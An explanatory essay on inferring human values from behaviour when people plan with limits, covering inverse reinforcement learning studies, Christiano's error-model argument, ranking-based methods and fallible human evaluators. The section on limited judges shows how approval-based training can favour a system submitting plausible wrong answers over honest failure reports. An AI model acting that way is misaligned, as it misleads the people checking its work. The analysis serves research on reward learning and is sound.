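Jarrett and colleagues simulated two doctors who tended to diagnose after two tests. One was too optimistic about how informative the tests were, and the other read them correctly but needed too little evidence to diagnose. A wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times as bad as a correct one was good, but when the researchers applied ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, they got ratios of about 2.7 and 2.6, so both doctors seemed to care too little about misdiagnosis. A hospital system that adopted either reward function would learn to diagnose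 too early, and nobody would know to teach the optimistic doctor how reliable the tests are. When the researchers fixed the payoffs at their true values and inferred the doctors' limits instead, they could tell the two apart.

They then examined records of 1,737 patients in a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease, in which clinicians decided whether to order a brain scan. The researchers set the cost of a scan at 1 unit and the benefit of being more than 90% sure of the patient's condition at 2.5. On their measure, clinicians were somewhat optimistic overall, but almost neutral with women, people over 75 and carriers of a gene that raises the risk of dementia.

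The result depends on the payoffs being right. If clinicians cared more about catching dementia early in these groups, a model with the same payoffs for every patient would have to attribute the difference to the clinicians' beliefs, and so mistake a difference in values for a bias. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning made the reverse mistake with the simulated doctors. Jarrett and colleagues describe their parameters as an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour, and leave open how far the data determine them. The method is most convincing where there is an outside standard for the payoffs, such as the measured harm of a wrong diagnosis.

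### Whether effort is part of what the person wants

Once the observer has separated the cost of thinking from the other rewards, someone has to decide whether an assistant should count that cost when working out what is good for the person. One view is that it should, because mental effort is something she wants to avoid, like pain or expense. The other is that it should not, because mental effort is an obstacle to her goals.

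Ana's choices show why the answer matters. Suppose the assistant can tell which option is usually better for her and offers to pick it every time. Her payoff would then be 4. When she chooses for herself, she picks the better option 88% of the time and gets an average payoff of 3.76, with an information cost of 0.33.

| How to read Ana's choices | Her gain if the assistant chooses |
|---|---|
| Mistakes, and effort does not count | +0.24 |
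| Mistakes, and effort counts | +0.57 |
| Changing tastes that the observer can't see | −0.13 |

The last row comes from the economists' models, which Rawat and Rust describe as dynamic versions of random utility models. On the days when Ana takes the option that is usually worse, it suits her better, so she averages 4.13 by choosing for herself. Her choice probabilities are the same as under costly attention, but here an assistant that overrode her would harm her. An observer can test whether her choices reflect mistakes or changing tastes by making the options easier to compare, which should make mistakes rarer but not changes in taste.

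The case for counting effort is that people trade it against other things they value. Someone who gives up $120 to avoid an hour of small print has made the same kind of choice as someone who pays for a taxi to avoid a walk. Dewan and Neligh suggest that the cost of information might include the effort of counting, the strain of estimating and the value of the time spent. A person bears all of these when she thinks, whether or not the result is useful. An assistant that ignored them would keep giving her decisions to make and material to read, because each made her choices slightly better.

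The case against is that if a friend told her the other plan was $120 cheaper with the same cover, she would switch and be glad of it. Her reluctance to read was not a reason to prefer the old plan, just as a sore foot is not a reason to prefer the nearest restaurant. She may also regret having thought so little.

The cost of thinking that a model infers may not be something the person feels. Jarrett and colleagues derive their costs from fixed limits on how much information a person can process, so the cost measures how much better she would do if the limit were slightly higher. She may be thinking as hard as she can without minding it, in which case an assistant has no unpleasant effort to spare her.

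Behaviour can't show whether a person dislikes thinking or is unable to think more, since the same choices fit both. Deciding between these views requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. But the two views often agree in practice if the assistant separates the effort of thinking from the value of the options. It should judge the health plans by what they give her, and count effort only when it is about to ask her to think or could save her from thinking. If the assistant can compare the plans by itself, then under both views it should find her the cheaper one and ask her to confirm.

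They disagree when only she can supply the information. Suppose the best plan depends on her health and her tolerance for risk. Asking her fifty questions would take an hour and lead to a plan worth $120 more to her than her current one. Asking only the five most useful questions would take six minutes and lead to a plan worth $90 more. An hour of questions is as bad for her as losing $150, so six minutes is as bad as losing $15.

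An assistant that ignores effort asks all fifty questions, because $120 is more than $90. If her effort does count, this leaves her $30 worse off than asking nothing. An assistant that counts effort asks five questions, which leaves her $75 better off. An assistant that never separated effort from her other rewards infers from her years of renewals that she likes her current plan, so it asks nothing. Unlike the other two, it would leave her on that plan even if it could do the whole comparison itself.

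Counting five questions' worth of effort seems the better policy here, but this depends on the $150 reflecting a real dislike of questionnaires. If she avoids them because she expects them to be worse than they are, the assistant could ask the first five questions, then ask whether she minds going on. If she would pay $40 for someone else to choose her plan, that is evidence that she dislikes the task itself and a rough measure of how much.

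The assistant should not assume that thinking is always a burden. People choose to do crosswords, and the participants in the experiment by Liu and colleagues made an effort to be right for a fraction of a cent. Someone choosing a present or deciding about her own medical treatment may want to do the thinking herself, even if an assistant would reach the same answer sooner. For her, time spent deciding should be a positive term in the reward function.

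## Testing whether a more realistic planner recovers better values

Replacing the logit rule with a bounded planner almost always changes the reward function that an observer infers. Researchers need a separate test to tell whether the new reward function is closer to what the person values. They use four measures, and a method can do well on one and poorly on another.

### Four yardsticks

The easiest test is to fit a model to some of a person's actions and check how well it predicts the others, which requires no knowledge of the person's values. The modeller can also simulate a person with a chosen reward function and planner, then check whether the method recovers that reward function from the simulated behaviour. A third option is to study real people whose reward function is known because an experimenter told them what to aim for or paid them by a fixed rule. Finally, the modeller can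 build a policy or an assistant on the inferred reward function and measure regret, the amount of reward the person loses as a result.

A model can predict behavior well even if its reward function is wrong. In the red-light example, the observer who gets the driver's horizon wrong still predicts her braking perfectly as long as she always approaches the light at the same speed. The Google Maps study's large reward for a wrongly mapped road is another example.

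Regret and the error in the reward function can also rank two methods in opposite orders. The cyclist values the pleasant start of the lane at 3 and the hill at −4, so the main road, worth 0, is better for her. Suppose one method estimates the hill at −2.5 and another at −12. The first estimate is much closer, but an assistant using it would send her down the lane, while an assistant using the second would correctly choose the road. On a different lane with the same hill but a start worth 8 to her, the first assistant would correctly choose the lane, and the second would choose the road, which is 4 units worse for her.

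A ranking by regret therefore holds only for the situations tested. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) compares reward functions directly for this reason. People infer a reward function to use it in new environments, and in some of these a small error causes a large loss. But a direct comparison can count differences that don't matter. For example, adding 5 units to the value of every route doesn't change which route the cyclist chooses.

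### Why a short-sighted driver can reveal more

Researchers rarely know a real person's reward function, and asking for it does not solve the problem. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that experimenters would have to know which biases affect people's answers, and would never notice if they were wrong. They therefore simulated people, changing one part at a time of the formula that a perfect planner uses to calculate values. The eight biases they simulated, each with an adjustable strength, included stopping the calculation after h steps, discounting the future too steeply, misjudging the odds, choosing noisily and caring only about the best moment of an experience.

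Chan and colleagues tested these people in 20 random problems with 10 situations each. The observer saw up to 30 steps and had 64 candidate reward functions. Its score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it finally gives the true reward function. An observer that learns nothing gives every candidate the same probability and scores 4.16. One that becomes confident in a wrong candidate and gives the true one a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9, which is worse than if it had ignored the behaviour.

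When the observer assumed the logit rule for people with systematic biases, inference could be worse than no inference. For example, in a grid with two rewards, a person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the bottom reward and walks to it. Under the logit rule, this is likely only if the bottom reward is nearly as large as the top one, or larger, so the observer draws a conclusion about the top reward, which she never considered.

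In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still made much better inferences than one who assumed the logit rule. The maze with two exits suggests why. An observer who thinks the woman looks four moves ahead, when she really looks three, still knows that she couldn't see the far exit. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a cut-off horizon and steep discounting, was better than assuming the logit rule. But each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have several at once, some of which nobody has described.

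Chan and colleagues also compared biased people with perfect planners, giving the observer the correct model in both cases. Seven of the eight biases, at some strength, made the person more informative than a perfect planner. They picked the best strength for each bias after seeing the results, and many other settings made inference harder, so this shows only that biases can help inference.

Their driving example shows how. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, and also wants to keep up her speed. The observer has to infer how much she cares about speed, starting from four equally likely possibilities. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars however much she cares about speed, so the observer learns nothing about this from her behaviour. A driver who plans three or five steps ahead does the same if she cares little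 about speed, but if she cares enough, she mistakenly starts to overtake the front car by leaving the road, which reveals her preference.

| Planning horizon | Log loss (1.39 with no inference) | Similarity of inferred and true weights | Return from using the inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.69 | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 7 steps | 1.38 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

The log losses are what a two-and-two split of the four possibilities would give at a horizon of three steps, and a three-and-one split at five steps. The other two columns come from a different method of inference, applied to one true reward function. A similarity of 1 means that the inferred weights have the right proportions. A return of 1 is the best possible under the true reward function, and 0 is the return from driving straight ahead at constant speed. The best horizon differs between the two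 measures. At seven steps, the inferred weights are badly wrong, yet a car that used them would drive fairly well in this scene.

Chan and colleagues made the observer's task easier by giving it the exact horizon and starting the search for the weights in the last two columns from their true values. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so even the driver with the longest horizon looks only 0.7 seconds ahead. A driver who planned a whole overtaking manoeuvre might reveal more or less than any of these three drivers.

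Noise can be informative in the same way. Suppose one option is worth 1, 2 or 3 units to someone and the other is worth nothing. If she chooses perfectly, she always takes the first option, so her choices can't show which value is right. If she follows the logit rule with a beta of 1, she takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, and a long enough record of her choices will distinguish the three values. This works only if the observer knows beta, since a higher beta has the same effect on her choices as a higher value.

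### How much a fitted beta can repair

To show that a bounded planner is worth the trouble, a modeller should compare it with the best simple alternative, a logit rule with a well-chosen beta. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) compared three observers. The first used a default beta of 1, the second fitted beta to the person by first watching her pursue four reward functions it already knew, and the third had the correct model of her biases.

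The simulated people walked across a 10 by 10 grid of coloured squares, and the observer used five walks to infer how much they valued each of four colours. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret on a scale where 0 means doing as well as with the true reward function and 1 means doing as badly as a random policy. When people discounted the future too steeply and also gave too much weight to the best moment of a walk, regret was 0.37 with the default beta, 0.11 with the fitted beta and 0.05 with the true model. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the true model's advantage over the fitted beta could be due to chance. Comparing the true model only with the default beta would overstate the benefit of modelling the biases, because most of the improvement comes from choosing beta well.

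For people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, the fitted beta did no better than the default. Regret grew as people became more optimistic or more pessimistic. The best beta for an optimistic person varied a lot between reward functions, so a value measured on one task did not carry over to the next.

Even a close fit to behaviour did not guarantee accurate reward inference. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with a discount factor of 0.1, who value reward at each step a tenth as much as at the step before. A logit rule matched their behaviour almost exactly, and the best-fitting beta hardly changed between reward functions. An observer using the fitted rule still inferred rewards less accurately than one using the true model, because all the candidate reward functions explained the behaviour about equally well.

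If beta has to be wrong, it is safer to underestimate it. Suppose a person picks an option that is 2 units worse than the alternative. With a beta of 1, the observer gives this mistake a probability of 12% under her true reward function and keeps that function in play. With a beta of 5, the probability is 0.005%, and the observer practically rules out the truth after a single slip. Underestimating beta makes the observer slower to reach a conclusion. (Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that any beta will do for someone who never makes mistakes, but it leaves out the denominator of the logit rule, so the simulations are better evidence.)

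The effect of underestimation also depended on the measure. It barely increased regret, but it did increase the distance between the inferred and true reward functions. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to reward functions that differ by a constant but lead to the same behaviour. Averaging over many candidates may also have contributed, since it makes the estimated rewards smaller without necessarily changing their order.

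They also tested seven real people, who gave demonstrations and compared pairs of walks for five reward functions that the experimenters assigned. For each function, the observer estimated beta from the person's feedback on the other four. Slippery controls made demonstrations difficult to give, and the fitted beta improved inference from them. It made little difference for comparisons, which people judged almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it could then avoid demonstrations from people who were bad at giving them.

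Assigning people a reward function is the most direct way to study real choices with a known one. But people may add goals of their own, such as being right. They also may not choose as carefully when pursuing an assigned goal as when pursuing their own, so a beta measured in the laboratory could be too high or too low outside it.

### When a small error in the planner stays small

No model of a person will ever be exact, so the usefulness of better models depends on whether small errors in the planner lead to small errors in the inferred reward function. Hong and colleagues show that small errors in the planner can lead to large errors in the reward. For any model of the person and any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every situation and for every reward function. Yet the squared error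 in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

For example, an observer sees someone turn a dimmer switch to full brightness and infers that she likes bright rooms. But suppose people who like dark rooms have an odd habit of choosing settings very close to full brightness. If the range of those settings is narrow enough, the habit hardly changes their overall behaviour, so the observer's model is nearly right about them. Yet anyone who knew about the habit would take this setting as strong evidence that she likes the dark. Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice because their construction places the habit exactly where the data fall.

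They also prove a reassuring result under an extra condition. Let D be the mismatch between the person's policy and the observer's model of it when both use the true reward function. It is the average of log(p/m) over her actions, where p is the probability that her own policy gives an action and m is the probability the model gives it. Then, on average,

(inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ 2D / c

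The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to the reward. The condition is that the logarithm of this probability, as a function of the reward, always curves downwards by at least c.

An observer with unlimited data picks the reward that makes the person's actions most probable under the model. No reward can make the model predict her better than her own policy does, so the chosen reward fits better than the true one by at most D. Because of the curvature, a reward at distance d from the chosen one fits worse by at least cd²/2. The true reward is therefore at most √(2D/c) from the chosen one. This version of the argument requires the curvature condition only for the observer's model, where a modeller can check it, although Hong and colleagues assume it for the person as well.

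If D is 0.01 and c is 0.5, the typical error is at most 0.2. If c is 0.005, the limit is 2, which may be as large as the rewards themselves. When c is low, behaviour hardly depends on the reward, as with the driver who merged however much she cared about speed, so an accurate planner can't help much.

The condition can fail in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 by 3 grid in which moving up is best if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the person move up has two possible ranges for the reward and may choose the wrong one.

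Another of their results puts an upper bound on D itself when the observer is wrong about how much someone discounts the future, but the bound is too loose to use as an estimate. In a grid with five actions and rewards up to 3, if the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the person uses 0.9, the bound is 1,200. The possible rewards in their experiment ranged only from 1 to 4.

Their experiments are more informative about typical cases. In grids with a risky route to a goal of unknown value, the error in the inferred value rose gradually as simulated people underestimated the risk or discounted too steeply. The same happened in a computer game about landing a spacecraft, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. Each test had only one unknown number, which makes it harder for one error to mask another.

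Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a program to copy their combined play. People often crashed because they did not allow for gravity. The researchers started with an observer that assumed near-perfect play and mixed in more and more of the copied policy. The error in the inferred position shrank smoothly along this one path from a wrong model to a right one. Because they improved the model by mixing in the correct answer, the result does not show that adding a planning horizon, or any other psychological detail, would move a model along such a path.

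D also differs from what an ordinary prediction test measures. D is the mismatch under the true reward function, so nobody can calculate it for a person whose values are unknown. A prediction test measures the mismatch that remains after the observer has adjusted the reward function to fit the person's behavior. In the red-light example, no mismatch remains at any single speed.

### Better predictions from the same reward function

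Kim and colleagues tested their situation-dependent horizon on drivers as well as pedestrians, using recordings of 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The table gives the share of actions that each method predicted correctly in new episodes.

| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| New reward function, one fixed horizon | 61.0% | 65.4% |
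| New reward function, one mix of horizons per episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| New reward function, horizon varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The three middle rows use the same reward function, which Kim and colleagues learned and froze before fitting the part of the model that chooses a horizon. The last 3.7 percentage points of the gain for pedestrians and the last 6.4 points for drivers therefore come entirely from a better description of planning. The rest of the gain over the standard method could come from a better reward function, the shorter horizons or both.

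Direct imitation did best in both tasks, but high accuracy can mean little in the driving task. The drivers did nothing 79.4% of the time, so always guessing "nothing" would match direct imitation and beat both methods that learn a reward function. Those two methods also had a worse average log loss (4.42 for the standard method and 1.51 for the new one) than the score of about 0.77 from ignoring the road and predicting each action at its overall frequency.

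The rewards inferred by the new and standard methods correlated at 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Repeated runs of the new method correlated with each other at 0.80 for pedestrians and 0.87 for drivers, and repeated runs of the standard method at 0.85 and 0.83. The usual correction for noisy measurements divides the correlation between methods by the geometric mean of the two correlations between runs, which gives about 0.91 for pedestrians and 1.0 for drivers. Most of the apparent difference between the methods is therefore noise from training.

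This agreement could mean that the standard method had already found roughly the right reward function, or that both methods make the same error. Kim and colleagues treat the reward function as a description of one person in one environment, and do not claim that it is the true one or would carry over elsewhere.

A high average correlation can also hide differences in the situations that matter most. Kim and colleagues sorted the pedestrians' situations into ten groups and compared how strongly each reward function favoured stepping forward over waiting, on a scale from −1 to 1. In one set of training runs, the reward functions differed by at most 0.08 in eight of the groups. The largest difference, 0.05 against 0.20, was for people standing off the road with a car very close, a case that an assistant helping people cross would need to get right.

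Players scored points for moving forward and finishing early, lost points for collisions, and earned a bonus based on their score, so the scoring rules provided a reward known independently of either method. Kim and colleagues gave both methods the payoffs for finishing and crashing, then compared the learned rewards with each other. Comparing them with the rest of the scoring rules would have tested the recovered values more directly, although players may have cared about more than points.

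They did compare the inferred horizons with people's self-reported impulsiveness. Drivers who described themselves as more impulsive changed their horizons more near another vehicle, with a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for their scores. For pedestrians, the corresponding correlation was −0.25, which could be chance. Pedestrians shortened their horizons near cars, so the negative correlation also fits the idea that impulsive people react more strongly. This is some evidence that the inferred horizons reflect something about the person, but it doesn't show whether the inferred rewards are right.

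### Judging a claim of improvement

A reader who meets a claim that a bounded planner recovers people's values better can check it against these questions:

- Does the study know the true reward function? If it reports only predictions, it supports a claim about behaviour. The language and chess results of Jacob and colleagues are of this kind.
- Is the logit rule in the comparison a strong one, with a beta fitted to this person and this task? For predictions, the comparison should also include direct imitation and always guessing the most common action.
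- Did the simulated people plan exactly as the winning model assumes, as the agents in the maze with five exits did? A harder test gives them a different horizon, a second bias or a planner that is not on the observer's list.
- What did the observer know in advance? An observer who has the correct horizon, or starts its search from the true weights, has an easier job than one that must infer limits and rewards together.
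- Do the test situations differ from the training situations in ways that separate the explanations, such as new speeds, distances or payoffs? New trips of the same kind will not expose a wrong reward function that happens to fit them.
- How much of the gain remains when the modeller keeps the reward function fixed and changes only the planner? That part of the gain says nothing about values.
- Does the behaviour depend on the reward at all? If many reward functions fit almost equally well, the study should report the whole range and not just the best one.
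- Do the inferred rewards differ more between methods than between repeated runs of one method? If they do, an outside measure of the person's values has to show which method is closer.
- What happens when an assistant uses each reward function in several new environments, including some where the two recommend different actions? Regret in a single familiar environment can be low by luck.

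## Deciding whether a system must model human limits to do better than people

A system that only has to act as people do can copy them. Direct imitation predicted the actions of both the pedestrians and the highway drivers better than any method that inferred a reward function. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that copying is not enough when the system should do better than the people it learns from, because it then needs a model of their mistakes.

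### Why accurate prediction is not enough

Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" goal inference problem is to use these to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows why the table alone isn't enough to solve it.

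A model that predicts a person perfectly also reproduces her mistakes, so making predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve a model, is not enough for a system to do better than she does. The system also needs some way to identify which parts of her behaviour to drop. A model of her mistakes provides this, and so also determines which parts to keep. If the error model classifies a mistake as a preference, the system will pursue something she never wanted, and if it classifies a preference as a mistake, the system will override her. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people well and match experts, but he sees no reason why it should show where people go wrong.

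He also doubts that anyone can write down a full model of human error. Evolution shaped the many interacting processes behind people's decisions, and the most principled account of what the brain optimises may be reproductive success, which is not what a value learner is meant to learn. He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doubts that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company.

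### A chess blunder under two models

Suppose a chess player takes a pawn with her queen, and four moves later her opponent traps the queen and takes it for nothing. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, so the capture loses her 8 points. An observer thinks the player may want to win, or may want to lose, perhaps because she is playing against a child. The observer is initially 99% sure that the player wants to win, and uses the logit rule with a beta of 1 to compare the capture with a quiet move worth 0. If the player wants to lose, every value changes sign.

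| Observer's model of the player | Chance of the capture if she wants to win | Chance if she wants to lose | Observer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the whole line of play | 0.03% | 99.97% | 97% sure she wants to lose |
| Looks two moves ahead | 73% | 27% | 99.6% sure she wants to win |

An assistant that relied on the full-depth model would help her lose, and a program that imitated her would also take the pawn. An assistant that relied on the depth-limited model would conclude that she wants to win, calculate further ahead than she can, and warn her about the trap. This assistant uses her limit to infer her goal but not to work out what she should do.

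The depth-limited model can also mistake deliberate losing for short-sightedness. If she is letting a child win by walking into four-move traps, each capture looks like simple greed and multiplies the odds that she wants to win by 2.7. Only a loss within her planning horizon is evidence against this. If she next takes a pawn with her queen where her opponent can capture the queen at once, the observer becomes 92% sure that she wants to lose.

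Building a strong chess program doesn't require this inference, because the rules of chess define the goal. Christiano's argument applies to systems that learn their goals only from people's behaviour. Researchers have found several other ways to give a system its goal.

### Goals that a program can check

In the online strategy game Generals.io, two players see only the part of the map near their own territory and try to capture each other's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained only by playing against itself, without any human games. Its only reward was +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32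 to 18.

An untrained player almost never captures a base, so the researchers still had to help the agent learn by starting with bases two to six steps apart and gradually moving them to the normal distance. An earlier agent by two of the same researchers, which first copied expert games and also received hand-designed rewards, reached the top 25. The two agents differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much the human data limited the earlier one. But the newer agent beat human players without a model of them.

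A computer can also check every step of a mathematical proof written in the programming language Lean. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's verdicts on individual steps as a training reward. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) instead gave existing language models Lean's feedback while they worked, and settled eight problems from a set of 236 listed as open. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the AI model Claude runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed its steps with several proof-checking programs, so verifying the proof did not require anyone to read it all.

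Human error can still enter when people write down the goal. Moalla and colleagues found several formal statements that did not express the intended conjecture. Their system "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, which has been proved, because its Lean translation left out a condition. Such an error is easier to find than a hidden preference because the statement is short and other people can read it, but no one can write a similar statement of what makes a good city.

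### Learning from ranked attempts

People can often recognise a better result than they can produce. In the experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, slippery controls made it difficult to demonstrate a good walk, but people compared pairs of walks almost perfectly.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used such rankings to do better than the demonstrator. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to give a reward to each situation, so that better-ranked attempts have higher totals. If R(A) is the total reward of attempt A, the probability that A ranks above B is

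P(A above B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the logit rule for two options with a beta of 1. A second program then learns to maximise the inferred reward.

Suppose three beginners reach heights of 10, 20 and 30 metres on a climbing wall. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward function that makes their climbs nearly optimal, so the reward function has to make stopping at 30 metres a good choice. Ranking the climbs by height instead supports a reward that increases with height, which makes 60 metres better than anything the beginners did. The ranking also rules out a reward function that is zero everywhere, under which any climb is optimal.

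Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained programs. It beat the best demonstration in seven of them. In Breakout, for example, it scored 221 against 32. The exception was Hero, where it scored zero against 13,235. Its most striking result, a score of over 32,000 in Q\*bert against a best demonstration of 800, is misleading because the learned reward predicted scores poorly and the program had found a repeatable trick of luring an enemy off the edge of the board. With demonstrations by human novices, T-REX beat the best one in three of five games, failing in Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge.

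T-REX could work with imperfect rankings. In a simulated running task, it performed well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Crowd workers who compared videos of the Atari demonstrations ranked 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, and T-REX trained on their answers still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

Later work removed some of the human effort but added other assumptions. A successor, D-REX, creates its own rankings by adding random actions to a copy of the demonstrator, assuming that more noise always means worse play. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that this assumption may not hold in more complex tasks, and that both methods can fail in situations absent from the demonstrations. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) adds a reward for exploring unfamiliar situations, but acknowledges that this works partly because the tasks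 reward novelty.

Rankings also give no information about two people who are equally good at different things. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) replace rankings with an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. Suppose a nurse's route round a ward earns 7 under a candidate reward function, and the best route earns 10. If the researcher sets her limit at 2, the candidate is ruled out, but with a limit of 4 it stays. The method keeps only the reward functions that pass this test for every demonstrator. Kim and colleagues prove that methods based on rankings or on the logit rule can keep a fixed error in cases where this one comes arbitrarily close to the right answer.

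The declared number is itself a small model of human limits. It represents how much a person loses through her mistakes, but not how she makes them. If it is set too low, the method can reject the true reward function.

### Learning what behaviour means from examples

Another approach is to collect behaviour from people whose goals are already known and train a network to predict the goal from the behaviour. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, do this without assuming any model of how people plan. Their network learns to predict the reward for a given situation from several recordings of someone's behaviour.

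One test used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it in a hidden target position. The network's training data covered 1,280 tasks, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. In the recordings, the arm only reached towards the target and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means the object reached the target and 0 means it got no closer. A robot trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and methods that imitated the recordings scored 0 or less. The network could also infer rewards from an arm that always reached for the wrong place, as long as the error was consistent enough to reverse. In a separate grid-world test, the network did at least as well as a method that first learned the planner and then inverted it, for every kind of biased planner tested.

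This avoids Christiano's argument because the labels supply the goal. But to label the training tasks, someone must already know what people want in them, and new behaviour must come from the same kind of people in the same kind of situation. A network trained on beginners' chess games would learn that walking into a four-move trap is weak evidence about a player's goal, and would then misinterpret a grandmaster's deliberate sacrifice.

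Programs generated all the recordings of the robot arm, so the experiments do not show how many examples would be needed if the recordings came from people. With 80 tasks, 100 labelled situations per task, and recordings in which the arm circled a wrong position, the score for picking and placing fell to 0.02, compared with 0.78 for the full dataset. Where the labelled situations did not cover everything a robot might try, the robot sometimes found ways to collect the inferred reward without doing the task.

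### When the judges have limits too

Rankings and ratings help only if people can tell good work from bad, and recent studies suggest they often can't. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked three AI agents' judgments of teaching videos. Some of the judgments contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct judgments. Even when they noticed a problem, they often left their own ratings unchanged. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators of chatbot answers gave credit for length, fluency and the number of references, whether or not the references were credible.

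A system trained on such approval can learn to produce work that looks right. Suppose that checkers approve 90% of correct work and 56% of plausible errors, as the experts did in *EduPanel*. If a system solves half of the hard problems it attempts and openly reports failure on the rest, it wins approval 45% of the time. If it always submits a plausible wrong answer, it wins approval 56% of the time. Reporting failures wins more approval only on problems that the system solves more than 62% of the time, so on harder problems training favors plausible wrong answers.

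Better AI does not necessarily make the checkers' job easier. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that inspectors are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In its example, an agency wrongly approves 20 of 1,000 harmful applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, the agency wrongly approves 30. This calculation is theoretical, but it shows why accuracy per decision is a poor guide to total harm.

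Uneven attention can mislead a learner even when most evaluators prefer the better answer in every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models evaluators as rationally inattentive, attending more closely to some comparisons than others. Suppose evaluators compare three answers, each pair equally often. Answer A is the best but takes a long time to check, B is fairly good, and C is plainly bad. Evaluators barely check A, so they prefer it to each of the others only 55% of the time, but they prefer B to C 95% of the time.

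The majority is right about all three pairs. The standard method for learning from comparisons, which uses the same formula as T-REX, has to give each answer a single value. The best fit to these percentages puts B above A by 0.44 and predicts that people prefer B to A 61% of the time, but they do so 45% of the time. A system trained on these values would learn to write answers like B, and more comparisons of the same kind would not fix this. If evaluators paid equally little attention to every pair, the values would shrink but stay in the right order.

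Here a model of human limits becomes useful again, as a model of the judge. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lets the rationality parameter beta depend on the answer under review, whereas earlier methods changed it only between evaluators or types of feedback. Making judging easier can also reduce people's errors, without any model of how they think. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people used AI help to choose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, people who received "evaluative" support, designed to help them weigh the options themselves, chose correctly 28 percentage points more often than people who saw a conventional explanation of the AI's answer.

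### What a rational model of a person leaves out

Tan Zhi-Xuan, who worked on the program that inferred goals in the gem maze, has since argued that bounded models solve only part of the problem. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) favour resource rationality as a way to connect behaviour with preferences. It gives modellers a principle for predicting errors not yet listed, and it allows for mistakes while giving more weight to decisions made after longer thought. They suggest that it may also avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because it restricts how a person might be thinking. This restriction is an assumption, though, and it helps only to the extent that people use their limited mental resources well.

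Their main objection is that most resource-rational models still infer a single reward function to describe what a person wants. A reward that depends only on the current situation can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, which depends on what the person said earlier. A single reward function also assumes that people can always weigh their values against each other. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may have no answer to which is better, even with unlimited time to think. A bounded planning model would treat her hesitation as noise or as a cost of thinking.

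Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and revise them as they learn and their circumstances change. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) raises a similar concern about the comparisons used to train language models, because the way researchers ask for a preference may shape it. Even if a model of human limits can predict what someone would choose with more time, it doesn't settle whether an assistant should serve her present preferences or those she will have in ten years.

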